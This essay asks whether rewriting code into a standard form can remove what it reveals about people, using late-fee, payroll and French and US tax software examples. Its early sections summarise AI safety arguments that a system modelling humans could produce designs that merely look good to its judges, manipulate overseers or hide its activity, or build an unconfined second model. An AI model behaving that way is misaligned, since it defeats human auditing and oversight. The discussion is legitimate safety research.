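# What a program does as a description of human activity that rewriting the code cannot remove

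## Why anyone would want code that says nothing about people

Source code is the text programmers write to make software. Part of it instructs the machine, and the rest (comments, indentation, the choice of names for variables and functions) is for human readers. Canonicalization rewrites a program into a standard form, removing differences of style without changing the program's behaviour. Behaviour here means how the program maps inputs to outputs, including its exchanges with users and other systems.

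Interest in what rewritten code still reveals about people comes from AI safety research, where some have asked whether powerful AI systems would be safer if they knew very little about humans. These systems would still need something to learn from, and code looks promising because there is a lot of it and it seems to be about machines.

### The case against human models

A human model is any representation inside an AI system of how people think, behave or judge. Much safety research tries to build such models because human values are hard to write down, so the system infers them from what people say, do and approve of. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post from early 2019. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

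Their main example is an AI system that designs the mass transit network of a new city. The engineers first run it in a sandbox on invented city data and review its designs, along with the arguments and metrics it gives in their favour. The judges have only their own judgement to rely on, so they cannot directly check whether a design that looks good is good. If the system contains information about transit but none about its judges, a design that looks good most likely does so because it is good. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may well produce bad designs that look good wherever those are easier to find than good ones.

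Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. When a system models humans, the mutual information between its outputs and the judges who audit them rises, so the audit becomes less independent. They compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers and whose score keeps rising after it has stopped reflecting knowledge of the subject.

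Even if the system has no information about people, the audit is not fully independent. Engineers who reject odd-looking designs and debug the system until its designs look right are selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant grant this, but they expect the selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not within the system's own search for an answer.

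Manipulation is their other large worry. A system can hide its activity from its overseers, or talk them into something, much more easily if it has a good psychological model that predicts which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They think a system that models people accurately is only a small design error away from one that uses the model against them. They also raise two more speculative concerns, that a detailed enough model of a person might itself deserve moral consideration, and that it might act as an agent with aims of its own. They do not regard any of these arguments as decisive.

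Kumar and Garrabrant also listed reasons why human models are hard to avoid. They warned that even tasks that look independent of people carry at least a little information about their origins in human motives. A transit network is for passengers, so it is hard to state the problem without describing them. Puzzles are a subtler case, because their design carries information about the designer. If this holds for puzzles, it ought to hold more strongly for software, most of which exists because somebody wanted a job done. But Kumar and Garrabrant thought that training in a procedurally generated virtual world was much less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video.

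### STEM AI and the problem of oversight

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such proposal, called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a neural network, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside those problems. The hope is that the system can solve hard technical problems but has little ability to trick anyone.

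Hubinger found several weaknesses in STEM AI. The best possible solver of STEM problems would probably still acquire instrumental goals that set it against people, so the training objective is not safe in itself, and safety depends on preventing such goals from forming in practice. Confining the model to the sandbox may not prevent this, because a model that considers only technical matters could build a second model that considers other things. The range of uses is also narrow, although he thought that solving problems such as protein folding could by itself bring enormous economic benefits. His most awkward objection is that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment research, because its safety comes from not thinking about people at all. It could therefore make powerful AI easier to build without helping to make it safe.

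Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised another difficulty when he and Garrabrant discussed human models in February 2021. A developer who avoids human models also gives up human oversight of the system's reasoning, because a system under such oversight is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy it. Feedback on results need not have this effect, since the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who checks it. But nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of people, so feedback on reasoning carries information about the overseers. Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up, but add perhaps one per cent in a sales or marketing system.

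Garrabrant accepted the mechanism, and had raised it himself as a drawback of oversight. By then his main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought an overseer with crude tools might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but that telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones was close to hopeless. A ban on all human modelling would at least be enforceable. Neither man thought the approach likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted people to investigate it anyway because none of the alternatives satisfied him, while Shah would have put the effort into better oversight.

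The proposal concerns AI systems that learn from technical material from the start, not the ones in wide use today. Developers train frontier language models on enormous quantities of human text, so removing the people from the code would achieve very little while the novels, news reports and forum threads stayed in. The most similar existing models may be those of Polymathic AI, a project that Shirley Ho leads at the Flatiron Institute. The Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) contrasts these science models with general ones that learn from text, web images and online video. The project's motive is grounding in physical reality, not safety, and it does not require a strict absence of human content.

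STEM AI in its strict form would require a human-free corpus, meaning training data from which a system can learn nothing about people. For program code, the obvious way to approach that ideal is canonicalization.

### What each step of canonicalization removes

Suppose that a programmer at a lending library writes this function in the language C:

```c
int late_fee(int days_late, int member) {  // Dana: members get 3 days' grace
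    int grace = member ? 3 : 0;
    if (days_late > grace) puts("Your book is overdue.");
    return days_late > grace ? 25 * (days_late - grace) : 0;
}
```

The function takes the number of days a book is late and a flag that is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Members have three days' grace. After that, the function prints a notice and returns a fee of 25 cents a day.

**Comments and layout.** Deleting the comment removes Dana's name and the only English statement of the rule. A formatting tool then standardizes indentation, spacing and the placement of brackets. This is the easy part, because common tools unify most layout features automatically, according to *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022).

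**Identifiers.** An identifier is a name that the programmer gives to a variable, function or type. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SK2Decompile*, describe a procedure for replacing them. Their program parses the code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents it as a tree of its grammatical parts, and walks through the tree, swapping each name for a generic label and a number. It leaves a reserved list alone, with standard types such as `int` and library functions such as `memcpy`. In one of their examples, `entry->key->obj.marker` turns into `var3->field2->field3`. The same treatment turns the library function into this:

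```c
int func1(int var1, int var2) {
    int var3 = var2 ? 3 : 0;
    if (var1 > var3) puts("Your book is overdue.");
    return var1 > var3 ? 25 * (var1 - var3) : 0;
}
```

The words "late", "fee", "member" and "grace" have gone. For a human reader this is probably the largest single loss in the whole sequence.

**AST normalization.** Dana tests twice whether the book is late enough to matter, once for the notice and once for the fee, and uses the compact `?:` form for choices. Another programmer would have written one `if` with both actions inside it. A normalizer converts the syntax tree to one chosen form. Horlboge and colleagues wrote 13 such rules for C, which unify layout and names, reduce the variety of data types and simplify control structures. Such rules remove local habits, but they would have trouble with the paper's four versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common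 divisor, where one takes remainders and another subtracts repeatedly.

A good deal of personal style survives such rules. Horlboge and colleagues collected solutions by 30 programmers to the same eight contest problems, removed comments and layout differences, and ran two existing attribution methods on the files. The methods named the right programmer 69 and 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing. Normalization cut this to 20 and 15 per cent, but both methods rose to about 53 per cent when they were also trained on normalized code. Half of the files in that test were in their original form, so the rate for normalized files alone may be lower. The result is clearer for Tigress, an obfuscation tool that rewrites programs far more drastically. After training on its output, the better method still identified about a quarter of the programmers.

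Horlboge and colleagues also proved that no general method can anonymize code perfectly. A perfect method would have to turn any two programs with the same behaviour into the same text, because any remaining difference could serve as a clue to the author. Comparing the anonymized texts would then show whether any two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can determine in general. This alone rules out a strictly human-free corpus. Still, these clues concern the author's habits, and a system can learn very little about what persuades people from the way someone writes loops.

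**Compilation to an intermediate representation.** Compilers do not go straight from source text to machine instructions. They first produce an intermediate representation (IR), a simplified code on which they carry out their optimizations. In a plain notation, with `a` and `b` for the two inputs, the function might come out like this:

```
t1 = 3 if b is not 0, otherwise 0
if a <= t1, go to L1
call puts "Your book is overdue."
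t2 = a - t1
t3 = t2 * 25
return t3
L1: return 0
```

The two tests have merged into one. Loops and conditionals have become jumps, and Dana's way of arranging the choices has mostly disappeared.

**Stripped machine code.** The compiler then generates machine instructions, and another tool can strip the result. Abusabha and Hwang (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* that compilation itself discards variable types, function boundaries and control structures. Stripping removes the debugging symbols, which include function names and type information (*BinXSight*, 2026). `func1` is now only an address, for which analysis software invents a label such as `sub_401234`. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on analysing compiled programs, names, types, abstractions and design intent may all be irreversibly lost by this point. Traces of the author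 can still remain. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) cites work by Caliskan and colleagues, who found enough style in compiled programs to identify their authors.

Some plainly human material is also left in by oversight. Every version of the function above still contains the sentence "Your book is overdue.", because renaming and compilation don't change text strings. The names of external library functions often remain too, since the program needs them to find those functions when it runs. The documentation of *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026), a dataset of compiled programs, notes that imported names such as `malloc` are unchanged in stripped files, and it provides one command to list them and another to list the strings. The code also keeps its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to write to a screen or open a network connection, for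 example.

A careful engineer can hide part of this by building the library code into the program and removing its names, or by scrambling the stored message. But the notice must still appear on the borrower's screen, because showing it is part of what the program does.

Suppose the engineer cheats a little and deletes the notice. The arithmetic still remains. With the flag set, the function returns zero until the first input exceeds 3; without it, until the input exceeds 0. From there the result grows by 25 per unit. Canonicalization has to keep all of this, since changing it would produce a different program. These numbers are a library's policy on lateness, with some leniency for members, and they are in the program because somebody decided how to treat borrowers, not because they follow from a theorem. The claim to examine is that rewriting can remove all or nearly all of a program's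 style but not its behaviour, and that the behaviour of most programs depicts people, whether or not a reader with only the code could recognize them.

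## What must survive when code is rewritten in a standard form

The late-fee function kept its numbers through every stage of rewriting. More generally, information theory sets a limit on what any tool can remove from a program without changing its behaviour.

### The bound

Pick a program at random from some collection and call it P. H stands for any facts about people that vary across the collection, such as who wrote each program or what rule an employer applies to its staff. T is a canonicalizer, so T(P) is the rewritten program. F is the program's behaviour, which you can picture as a table, possibly an infinite one, with the output for every input. Then

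I(H;F) ≤ I(H;T(P)) ≤ I(H;P)

I(H;P) is the mutual information between H and P, which is the average number of bits by which reading P reduces your uncertainty about H. Kumar and Garrabrant used the same measure in their argument about audits. One bit is enough to pick out one of two equally likely possibilities, and three bits are enough to pick out one of eight.

Both halves follow from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that computing on data cannot add to what the data reveals about something else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states that, for any function t, t(X) cannot have more mutual information with Y than X has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also covers random transformations, so the same limit applies to a tool that invents new names at random.

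The right-hand half holds because T's only input is P. The left-hand half holds because T preserves behaviour, so running T(P) on any input gives the table's entry for that input. F can therefore be computed from T(P), so it cannot carry more information about H than T(P) does.

The left-hand term, I(H;F), does not contain T. It depends only on what the programs do and how that varies with the facts about people, so a better canonicalizer cannot lower it. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes information as destroyed when different messages converge to the same message. A canonicalizer destroys information about authors in this way by turning many texts into one. But it may only merge texts that behave alike, because merging two programs with different behaviour would make at least one of them give wrong answers.

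Because P determines F, the information in the source also splits exactly into two parts:

I(H;P) = I(H;F) + I(H;P|F)

The last term is what someone who already knows the program's behaviour can still learn about people from its source code. Rewriting the code in a standard form can remove at most this information.

The bound assumes that T preserves behaviour exactly on every input, so it does not apply to methods that change behaviour on purpose. It also depends on what counts as behaviour. If running time counted, the versions of Euclid's algorithm that take remainders would no longer be equivalent to those that subtract, and more of the original would have to survive.

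### A payroll example in bits

Suppose every program in the collection calculates a week's wages, with time and a half for hours above a threshold. Eight programmers are equally likely to have written any program, and each has a style you can recognize from the code. The employer's overtime threshold is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 hours, and it does not depend on who wrote the program. H is the pair of author and threshold.

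Eight programmers and four thresholds make 32 possible pairs. The source code identifies the right pair, so it carries 5 bits, 3 about the author and 2 about the threshold. A perfect canonicalizer gives all eight programmers' versions of a rule the same text, so only four texts remain, and each reveals the threshold but nothing about the author. An imperfect one might still reveal which of two groups of four the author belongs to, which is 1 bit.

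| What the reader has | Bits about the author | Bits about the threshold | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original source | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Partly normalized code | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Perfect canonical form | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A single test run confirms the 2 bits in the bottom row. At a basic wage of 1 an hour, a 43-hour week pays 46.5, 45.5, 44.5 or 43.5, depending on which of the four thresholds applies. To get below 2 bits, a tool would have to rewrite programs with different thresholds as the same text. That text would return a single figure for the 43-hour week, so some employer's staff would get the wrong pay.

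The division between author and threshold depends on the two being independent. Suppose each programmer works for only one employer, and each threshold has two programmers. The author now determines the threshold, so the source carries 3 bits in total. The canonical form keeps 2 of those bits, which are as much about the author as about the employer, because the threshold narrows eight candidates to two. Even a perfect canonicalizer may not make code anonymous, because people can be recognized by what their programs do.

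A measurement in bits also doesn't reflect how much each distinction matters. In the original example, canonicalization removes 60 per cent of the information about people. It removes information about who wrote the code but leaves the rules for how employers treat their staff, so the percentage is a poor measure of progress towards a human-free corpus. Neither kind of information would help a system much in manipulating anyone, though a large collection of business software contains many rules about the treatment of staff.

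### Why a perfect canonicalizer is out of reach

A perfect canonicalizer gives two programs the same text exactly when they behave alike. Horlboge and colleagues relied on the fact that program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops (the halting problem).

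Given any program Q and input x, we can write one program that returns 0 immediately and another that runs Q on x, discards its output, and then returns 0. These two programs behave alike exactly when Q halts on x. A perfect canonicalizer would give them the same text exactly when they behave alike, so we could solve the halting problem by rewriting both and comparing the results.

A perfect canonical form still exists as a mathematical object. You could define it as the shortest program with the given behaviour, and break ties alphabetically. But no procedure finds it in every case, so every real tool leaves some equivalent programs with different texts.

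The proof depends on programs that may run forever. A Boolean circuit always finishes, because it is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops and a fixed number of input bits. You can therefore check whether two circuits are equivalent by trying every input. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues use this in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012, first presented in 2001) to define a circuit's canonical form as the first circuit in dictionary order that has the same size and computes the same function. You can find it by listing all circuits of that size in order and testing each on every input until one always agrees with the original. The search must end, because the original is on the list.

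Nobody could run this search on real software. The late-fee function takes two integers, typically 32 bits each, so it has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, checking one candidate circuit on all of them would take nearly 600 years, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with circuit size.

This definition also leaks a little information, because two circuits that compute the same function can still come out different if their sizes differ. The result might therefore reveal that an author was long-winded. In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) instead use the smallest equivalent circuit, with ties broken by dictionary order. That form depends only on F, so I(H;T(P)) exactly equals I(H;F). They point out that a computer could find it efficiently if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions can be checked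 quickly could also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

Perfect canonicalization is quick for some restricted kinds of program. An ordered binary decision diagram represents a function as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input bits, always asked in the same order. Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that each function has exactly one smallest diagram of this kind, and Goldwasser and Rothblum explain that software can find it efficiently when the starting diagram is of reasonable size. Perfect canonicalization is much harder for 3-CNF formulas, even though they are simple lists of conditions that must all hold, each with three ways to satisfy it. A fast perfect canonicalizer for these formulas would prove that P = NP, because it would provide a fast way to decide whether any two of them are equivalent.

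### Obfuscation as the limit of canonicalization

Barak and colleagues arrived at their dictionary-order circuit through work in cryptography. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but its code is unintelligible, which would let a company sell software without revealing its methods. Under the standard definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, you can efficiently compute from the rewritten code only what you could also compute by running the program on inputs of your choice.

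Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), they constructed a family of programs whose original code you can efficiently reconstruct from the code of any efficient program that behaves the same way, but not just by running it. For this family, behaviour determines the source, so I(H;F) equals I(H;P) and canonicalization removes nothing. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that a rewrite cannot always separate how someone wrote a program from what the program does.

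They therefore suggested a weaker aim, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function and both are obfuscated, no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which result came from which circuit. The dictionary-order search meets this requirement because it turns both circuits into the same one, but it is hopelessly slow. An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would approximate a perfect canonicalizer in practice. Its outputs would differ, but no reader with realistic computing power could use the differences. Cryptographers published the first plausible construction for general programs in 2013, but it was far too slow for practical use.

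Such a tool would hide an author's style without necessarily destroying it. In Shannon's terms, all 3 bits about the programmer might still be in the output, but only a reader with unlimited computing power could recover them. This is probably unavoidable. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that if an efficient obfuscator could make equivalent 3-CNF formulas nearly indistinguishable even to an unlimited reader, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level. Complexity theorists consider that very unlikely.

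A software watermark is a message hidden in a program, for instance to identify the buyer. Barak and colleagues note that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would defeat any watermarking scheme of the kind they define, in which the mark leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. It would also remove an author's style, which is in effect an unintended watermark. Barak and colleagues suggest that the seller could instead change the program's output on one random input and then obfuscate the result. The obfuscator preserves this mark because it is part of the program's behaviour, and even helps to conceal it. An overtime threshold survives for the same reason.

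Two rewritten programs can be indistinguishable and still both reveal a great deal. Goldwasser and Rothblum's best-possible obfuscation guarantees that whatever a reader can efficiently learn from the obfuscated program, the reader could also efficiently learn from any other program of similar size with the same behaviour. Anything about people that remains readable in the output is therefore also readable in every such program. This guarantee is relative, so the output may still reveal a lot. The guarantee plays roughly the same role for readers with limited computing power as I(H;F) does for readers with unlimited power.

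The two definitions are equivalent for efficient obfuscators. Suppose you can learn something from the obfuscated version of program A. If you have only program B, which behaves like A and is the same size, you can learn the same thing by obfuscating B yourself, because no efficient test can distinguish the result from the obfuscated A.

This argument fails for the dictionary-order search, which would take too long for any reader to run. By turning a tangled program into a tidy one, the search might expose something that nobody could have extracted from the original. Goldwasser and Rothblum's decision diagrams show how revealing a tidy form can be. Consider a program that returns 1 for one secret number and 0 for everything else, like a password check. With a 64-bit secret, someone who can only run the program may need up to 2^64 guesses. Someone with a decision diagram for it can reduce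 the diagram to its canonical form, which keeps no trace of the author, and read the secret from the result.

### When the bound is zero, and when nobody can use the information

I(H;F) can be zero. If every program in a collection computes greatest common divisors, F is the same throughout and carries no information about anyone. A perfect canonicalizer would then remove everything the source reveals about people. Establishing that a collection has human content therefore requires looking at what the programs do, because the bound alone cannot show it.

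A count of zero bits can also be misleading. If every employer in the payroll example used a 40-hour threshold, the threshold would carry no bits, but it would still be a rule about people's working lives. In Shannon's theory, as Finzi and colleagues note, information comes only from things that could have turned out otherwise. To count what a newcomer could learn from a universal rule, H would have to range over all the rules the newcomer thinks possible. The payroll calculation also assumes the reader already knows that the number in the code is an overtime threshold, which a system that has seen only code may not know.

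Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since enough computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an observer with unlimited computing power can find an infinite difference between two quantum states where a limited observer finds none.

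Xu and colleagues propose predictive V-information, a measure for limited readers, where V is the set of prediction methods the reader can use. It equals the reader's average error in predicting H without the data minus the average error with the data, each measured in bits using the best method in V. If V contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality can fail. For example, decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans, but it raises the V-information from almost zero to a useful amount.

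For a real learner, then, either half of the bound can fail. Suppose the library's programmer stores the overdue notice in scrambled form and the program unscrambles it just before printing. A rewriting tool that evaluates constant expressions in advance would leave the notice in the code in plain English, so canonicalization would make the program more informative about people. Simplification in general can have this effect. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) discusses whether information can increase when a computer reduces an expression to normal form, and suggests that much of computation's usefulness lies in "getting rid of the hay-stack, leaving only the needle". *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) likewise notes that deterministic processing can make explicit some structure that a limited observer could not reach before.

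The left-hand half does not hold when a learner can read code but cannot run it. Heavily obfuscated payroll code might be useless to such a learner, while a plain list of hours and wages would clearly show the threshold.

Resting a safety case on information being hard to extract would be unwise, because the difficulty depends on the reader. Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure a learner can extract from data with a fixed computing budget. They look for the model that compresses the data best within that budget, counting both the length of the model and the data it fails to predict, and they call the length of that model epiplexity. Under plausible assumptions about how neural networks train, epiplexity typically grows with the budget. People who propose a human-free corpus have very capable systems in mind, for which this protection is likely to be weakest.

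Encryption can still withstand a lot of computing power, and the computation needed to guess hidden values depends on how many there are. In one of Finzi and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30, a simple update rule for a row of 32 binary cells that is thought to be hard to run backwards. The researchers hid some of the starting cells. The model eventually predicted as well as possible, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as you would expect if it was trying every combination. In an easier task, where the hidden values were some of the probabilities behind a sequence of symbols, the model learned to estimate them from the sequence itself. Overtime thresholds are much more like the easier task, because there are few plausible values and every payslip for a long week reveals the right one.

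## Payroll and tax rules in bare arithmetic

The payroll programs in the last example differed in a single number. Real payroll code combines several rules, and a short function based on current United States law is enough to show what rewriting leaves of them. This one works out a week's take-home pay for an hourly worker in 2026, ignoring income tax:

```c
double net_pay(double hours[7], double hourly_rate, double paid_so_far) {
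    double worked = 0;
    for (int day = 0; day < 7; day++) worked += hours[day];

    double overtime = fmax(worked - 40, 0);
    double gross = hourly_rate * (worked - overtime) + 1.5 * hourly_rate * overtime;

    double room_under_cap = fmax(184500 - paid_so_far, 0);
    double social_security = 0.062 * fmin(gross, room_under_cap);

    double upper_band = fmin(gross, fmax(paid_so_far + gross - 200000, 0));
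    double medicare = 0.0145 * (gross - upper_band) + 0.0235 * upper_band;

    return gross - social_security - medicare;
}
```

The functions `fmax` and `fmin` return the larger and the smaller of two numbers. The code adds up the hours for seven days and calculates pay for any time above 40 hours at one and a half times the hourly rate. It then makes two deductions. The Social Security contribution, which mostly funds pensions, is 6.2 per cent of pay until the year's total reaches $184,500, and nothing after that. The Medicare tax, which funds health insurance for older people, is 1.45 per cent on pay up to $200,000 in the year and 2.35 per cent above it.

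Now replace every name, unroll the loop and write each maximum or minimum as a comparison. With `a1` to `a7` for the daily hours, `b` for the hourly rate and `c` for the pay so far this year, the function becomes:

```
t1 = a1 + a2 + a3 + a4 + a5 + a6 + a7
t2 = t1 - 40 if t1 > 40, otherwise 0
t3 = b * (t1 - t2) + 1.5 * b * t2
t4 = 184500 - c if c < 184500, otherwise 0
t5 = t3 if t3 < t4, otherwise t4
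t6 = c + t3 - 200000 if c + t3 > 200000, otherwise 0
t7 = t3 if t3 < t6, otherwise t6
return t3 - 0.062 * t5 - (0.0145 * (t3 - t7) + 0.0235 * t7)
```

Suppose an electrician on $80 an hour works nine hours on each of four days and ten on a fifth, every week of the year. That is 46 hours and $3,920 a week. After 47 weeks the electrician has earned $184,240, so week 48 starts $260 below the cap. Both versions go through the same values in that week:

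| Original | Rewritten | Value in both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `worked` | `t1` | 46 |
| `overtime` | `t2` | 6 |
| `gross` | `t3` | 3,920.00 |
| `room_under_cap` | `t4` | 260.00 |
| `social_security` | `0.062 * t5` | 16.12 |
| `upper_band` | `t7` | 0 |
| `medicare` | the last bracket | 56.84 |
| result | result | 3,847.04 |

The two versions also agree in the other weeks. Both return $3,620.12 in each of the first 47 weeks, $3,863.16 in weeks 49 to 51, when the contribution has stopped, and $3,828.60 in week 52, when the year's pay passes $200,000. Someone who could only run the rewritten version would still see the result for the same hours jump late in the year and dip in the last week.

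### Where the numbers come from

The first line adds seven numbers because the law counts hours by the week. *Determining the workweek*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines a workweek as a fixed, recurring period of 168 hours, or seven consecutive 24-hour periods. Restarting the overtime count every seven days is a human rule and, unlike the length of a day or a year, doesn't come from the Earth's motion.

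The function has no input for last week's hours, and this omission also encodes a rule, that overtime is calculated separately for each week. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an employee who works 30 hours one week and 50 the next must receive overtime for the second week, even though the average is 40. Pay does carry over from week to week, through `c`, and resets only at the new year.

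The 40-hour limit and the 1.5 multiplier come from one sentence of the Fair Labor Standards Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Maximum hours* section, an employer may not employ a covered worker for more than forty hours in a workweek without paying at least one and a half times the regular rate for the excess. For certain bulk distributors, the full premium starts only after 12 hours in a day or 56 in a week, according to another part of the U.S. Code, so different constants would indicate a different trade.

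In 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court said the overtime premium was meant to discourage overtime, which would spread the available work among more people and protect employees' health. The code doesn't include this purpose, so a system that learned from the function would learn that the forty-first hour costs more than the fortieth, but not that Congress hoped employers would hire someone else instead.

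The code doesn't have to contain the number 1.5. Another tool might apply the basic rate to all 46 hours, then add half that rate for each of the six hours over 40. The forty-first hour would still cost 1.5 times as much as the fortieth.

The function's most informative number about people is probably 184,500, the 2026 limit on earnings subject to the contribution. The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* page gives both the limit and the 6.2 per cent rate. The same limit applies to the earnings that count towards a pension.

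The cap follows average pay. The formula in the Social Security Administration's *Contribution & Benefit Base* takes the 1994 cap of $60,600, multiplies it by the national average wage of two years earlier and divides by that of 1992:

60,600 × 69,846.57 / 22,935.42 = 184,548.71

Rounding to the nearest $300 gives $184,500. The cap never falls, so this result applies only if it is at least as high as the previous year's cap. Anyone who knows the formula can work backwards to find that the average American wage in 2024 was between about $69,770 and $69,885. The Society of Actuaries' *Social Security Changes for 2026* explains that the administration gets this average from the wage forms employers file. The eight-line program therefore contains a constant derived from the earnings of the national workforce.

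The higher Medicare rate is the ordinary 1.45 per cent plus an extra 0.9 per cent on earnings above $200,000. Kiplinger's *9 Changes to Social Security in 2027* (2026) notes that this threshold is fixed by statute and does not rise with inflation. Couples who file jointly have a threshold of $250,000, but the function leaves that out because it only calculates what the employer withholds.

Together, the deductions take 7.65 per cent of an extra dollar below the cap, 1.45 per cent between the cap and $200,000, and 2.35 per cent above that. The steep fall and slight rise come from the tax rules rather than from mathematics: the pension contribution is capped, while the health tax is uncapped and adds a surcharge on high earners.

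The function describes a job and the rules that apply to it, not a particular worker, because the electrician's hours and wages are inputs that are gone when the run ends. It is a separate question whether someone with only the rewritten version could tell that it concerns wages.

### The French income tax after optimization

In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) put a whole national income tax through something close to this process. They rebuilt the software that the French tax authority, the DGFiP, uses to compute what each household owes. The authority writes its rules in M, a language it designed in 1990, and the 2018 rules take up 92,000 lines. About 35,000 more lines of C run the M rules several times with different settings.

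The researchers took more than a year to work out exactly what M programs do, at first by typing test cases into the tax authority's online simulator. They then wrote a new compiler, Mlang, which turns the rules into an intermediate representation, simplifies it and generates C or Python. The generated code gives the same results as the old system on all the tests the authority gave them.

The representation had 656,020 instructions before simplification. Mlang deletes code that affects no result, evaluates in advance whatever it can, and applies a few algebraic shortcuts. This left 129,683 instructions, about a fifth of the original, with every input and output kept and no change to anyone's tax.

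The counts then fell much further because the researchers also told the compiler which boxes on the tax form it could treat as blank and which results nobody needed. The simplified simulator that the authority publishes each year, with 228 inputs and 11 outputs, had 4,172 instructions left. With only marital status and the couple's two salaries as inputs, and only income tax as output, the count was 553.

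These smaller programs don't keep all of the original's behaviour. Most rules on deductions and credits disappear because the program no longer takes the inputs they need, much as the library's notice disappeared when the engineer cheated. The relevant figure for canonicalization is 129,683, which is only an upper limit on what has to stay, because Mlang, an ordinary optimizer, may have missed some redundancy. Still, the 553 instructions have to contain the tax brackets and the effect of marriage, since the answer depends on both.

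Merigoux and colleagues give two simplified rules that show what remains when the names are removed from a program. The first stops with an error if a taxpayer ticks both "single" and "married". Without names, it checks that two inputs add up to no more than 1. The second, for an invented tax break, gives households with three or more children 20 per cent of the tax owed if that exceeds a fixed minimum. Without names, it compares a count with 2 and chooses between two amounts. However the variables are renamed, someone who runs the rule can still find that the tax break starts at the third child.

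The optimizer also had to preserve two quirks of M, as any faithful rewrite must. A box that a taxpayer leaves blank has the value `undef`, which M does not always treat as zero. Multiplying `undef` by 0 gives `undef`, so the compiler can simplify "anything times 0" to 0 only if it can first show that the box is not blank. To round a positive number, M adds 0.50005, rather than the textbook 0.5, and then drops the fraction.

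The strongest sign that the compiled rules describe households comes from an experiment meant to find bugs. The researchers wanted new test cases, but most random combinations of answers are impossible for a real household and trigger an error. They used a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many automatically varied inputs, to collect every case that passed all the checks. It found around 30,000 valid tax returns, which they reduced to 275 that exercised the code in different ways. The fuzzer didn't need a definition of a family, because the program's own checks rejected the impossible cases. Many of these households may still be very unusual, even though their returns are valid.

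The project was meant to make the tax rules clearer. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues that expressing them in a cleaner language makes it possible to understand and debate French tax law in new ways. This gives reason to doubt that standardizing tax code would make it less informative about people.

### Direct File and its facts

Direct File, a free online tax filing service from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had a rather different design. 404 Media reported that about 300,000 people had used it when the agency released most of the service's code in 2025. Lawmakers were then debating whether to end the program, according to GovCIO Media's *IRS Makes Direct File Code Public as Lawmakers Debate Program's Fate*.

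The IRS's *Direct File*, the description that accompanies the code, explains that the software interprets the federal tax code as plain-language questions that people should be able to answer without looking anything up. The developers worked with the agency's lawyers on the questions and the logic, which reflect the law for the 2024 tax year. In alexthemark's *direct file is open source*, a member of the team describes the logic as facts that depend on one another and build up to a final refund or payment.

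The IRS calls this structure the Fact Graph. The taxpayer supplies some facts, and the software derives the rest. It can also process a half-finished return, so it needs a way to represent answers the taxpayer hasn't given yet. Unlike in M, a blank box in Direct File may mean that the taxpayer hasn't reached the question yet.

A canonicalizer could rename every fact in Direct File and list the facts in any order, because the order of their definitions doesn't matter. The order of M rules doesn't matter either, and Mlang sorts them itself. The canonicalizer could not change which facts depend on which, or how. It also could not change the questions, because taxpayers see them on screen in English or Spanish. Direct File therefore contains the law twice, as calculations and as text written for people with no tax training.

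The IRS's *Fact Graph Library* also contains sample returns for invented taxpayers, for use by testers. Its notes list the starting assumptions that the taxpayer has a Social Security number, is a citizen, and is not normally somebody else's dependent. Part of the arithmetic exists because people's husbands and wives die. Some samples, for example, concern a qualifying surviving spouse, a status for certain widows and widowers with a dependent child.

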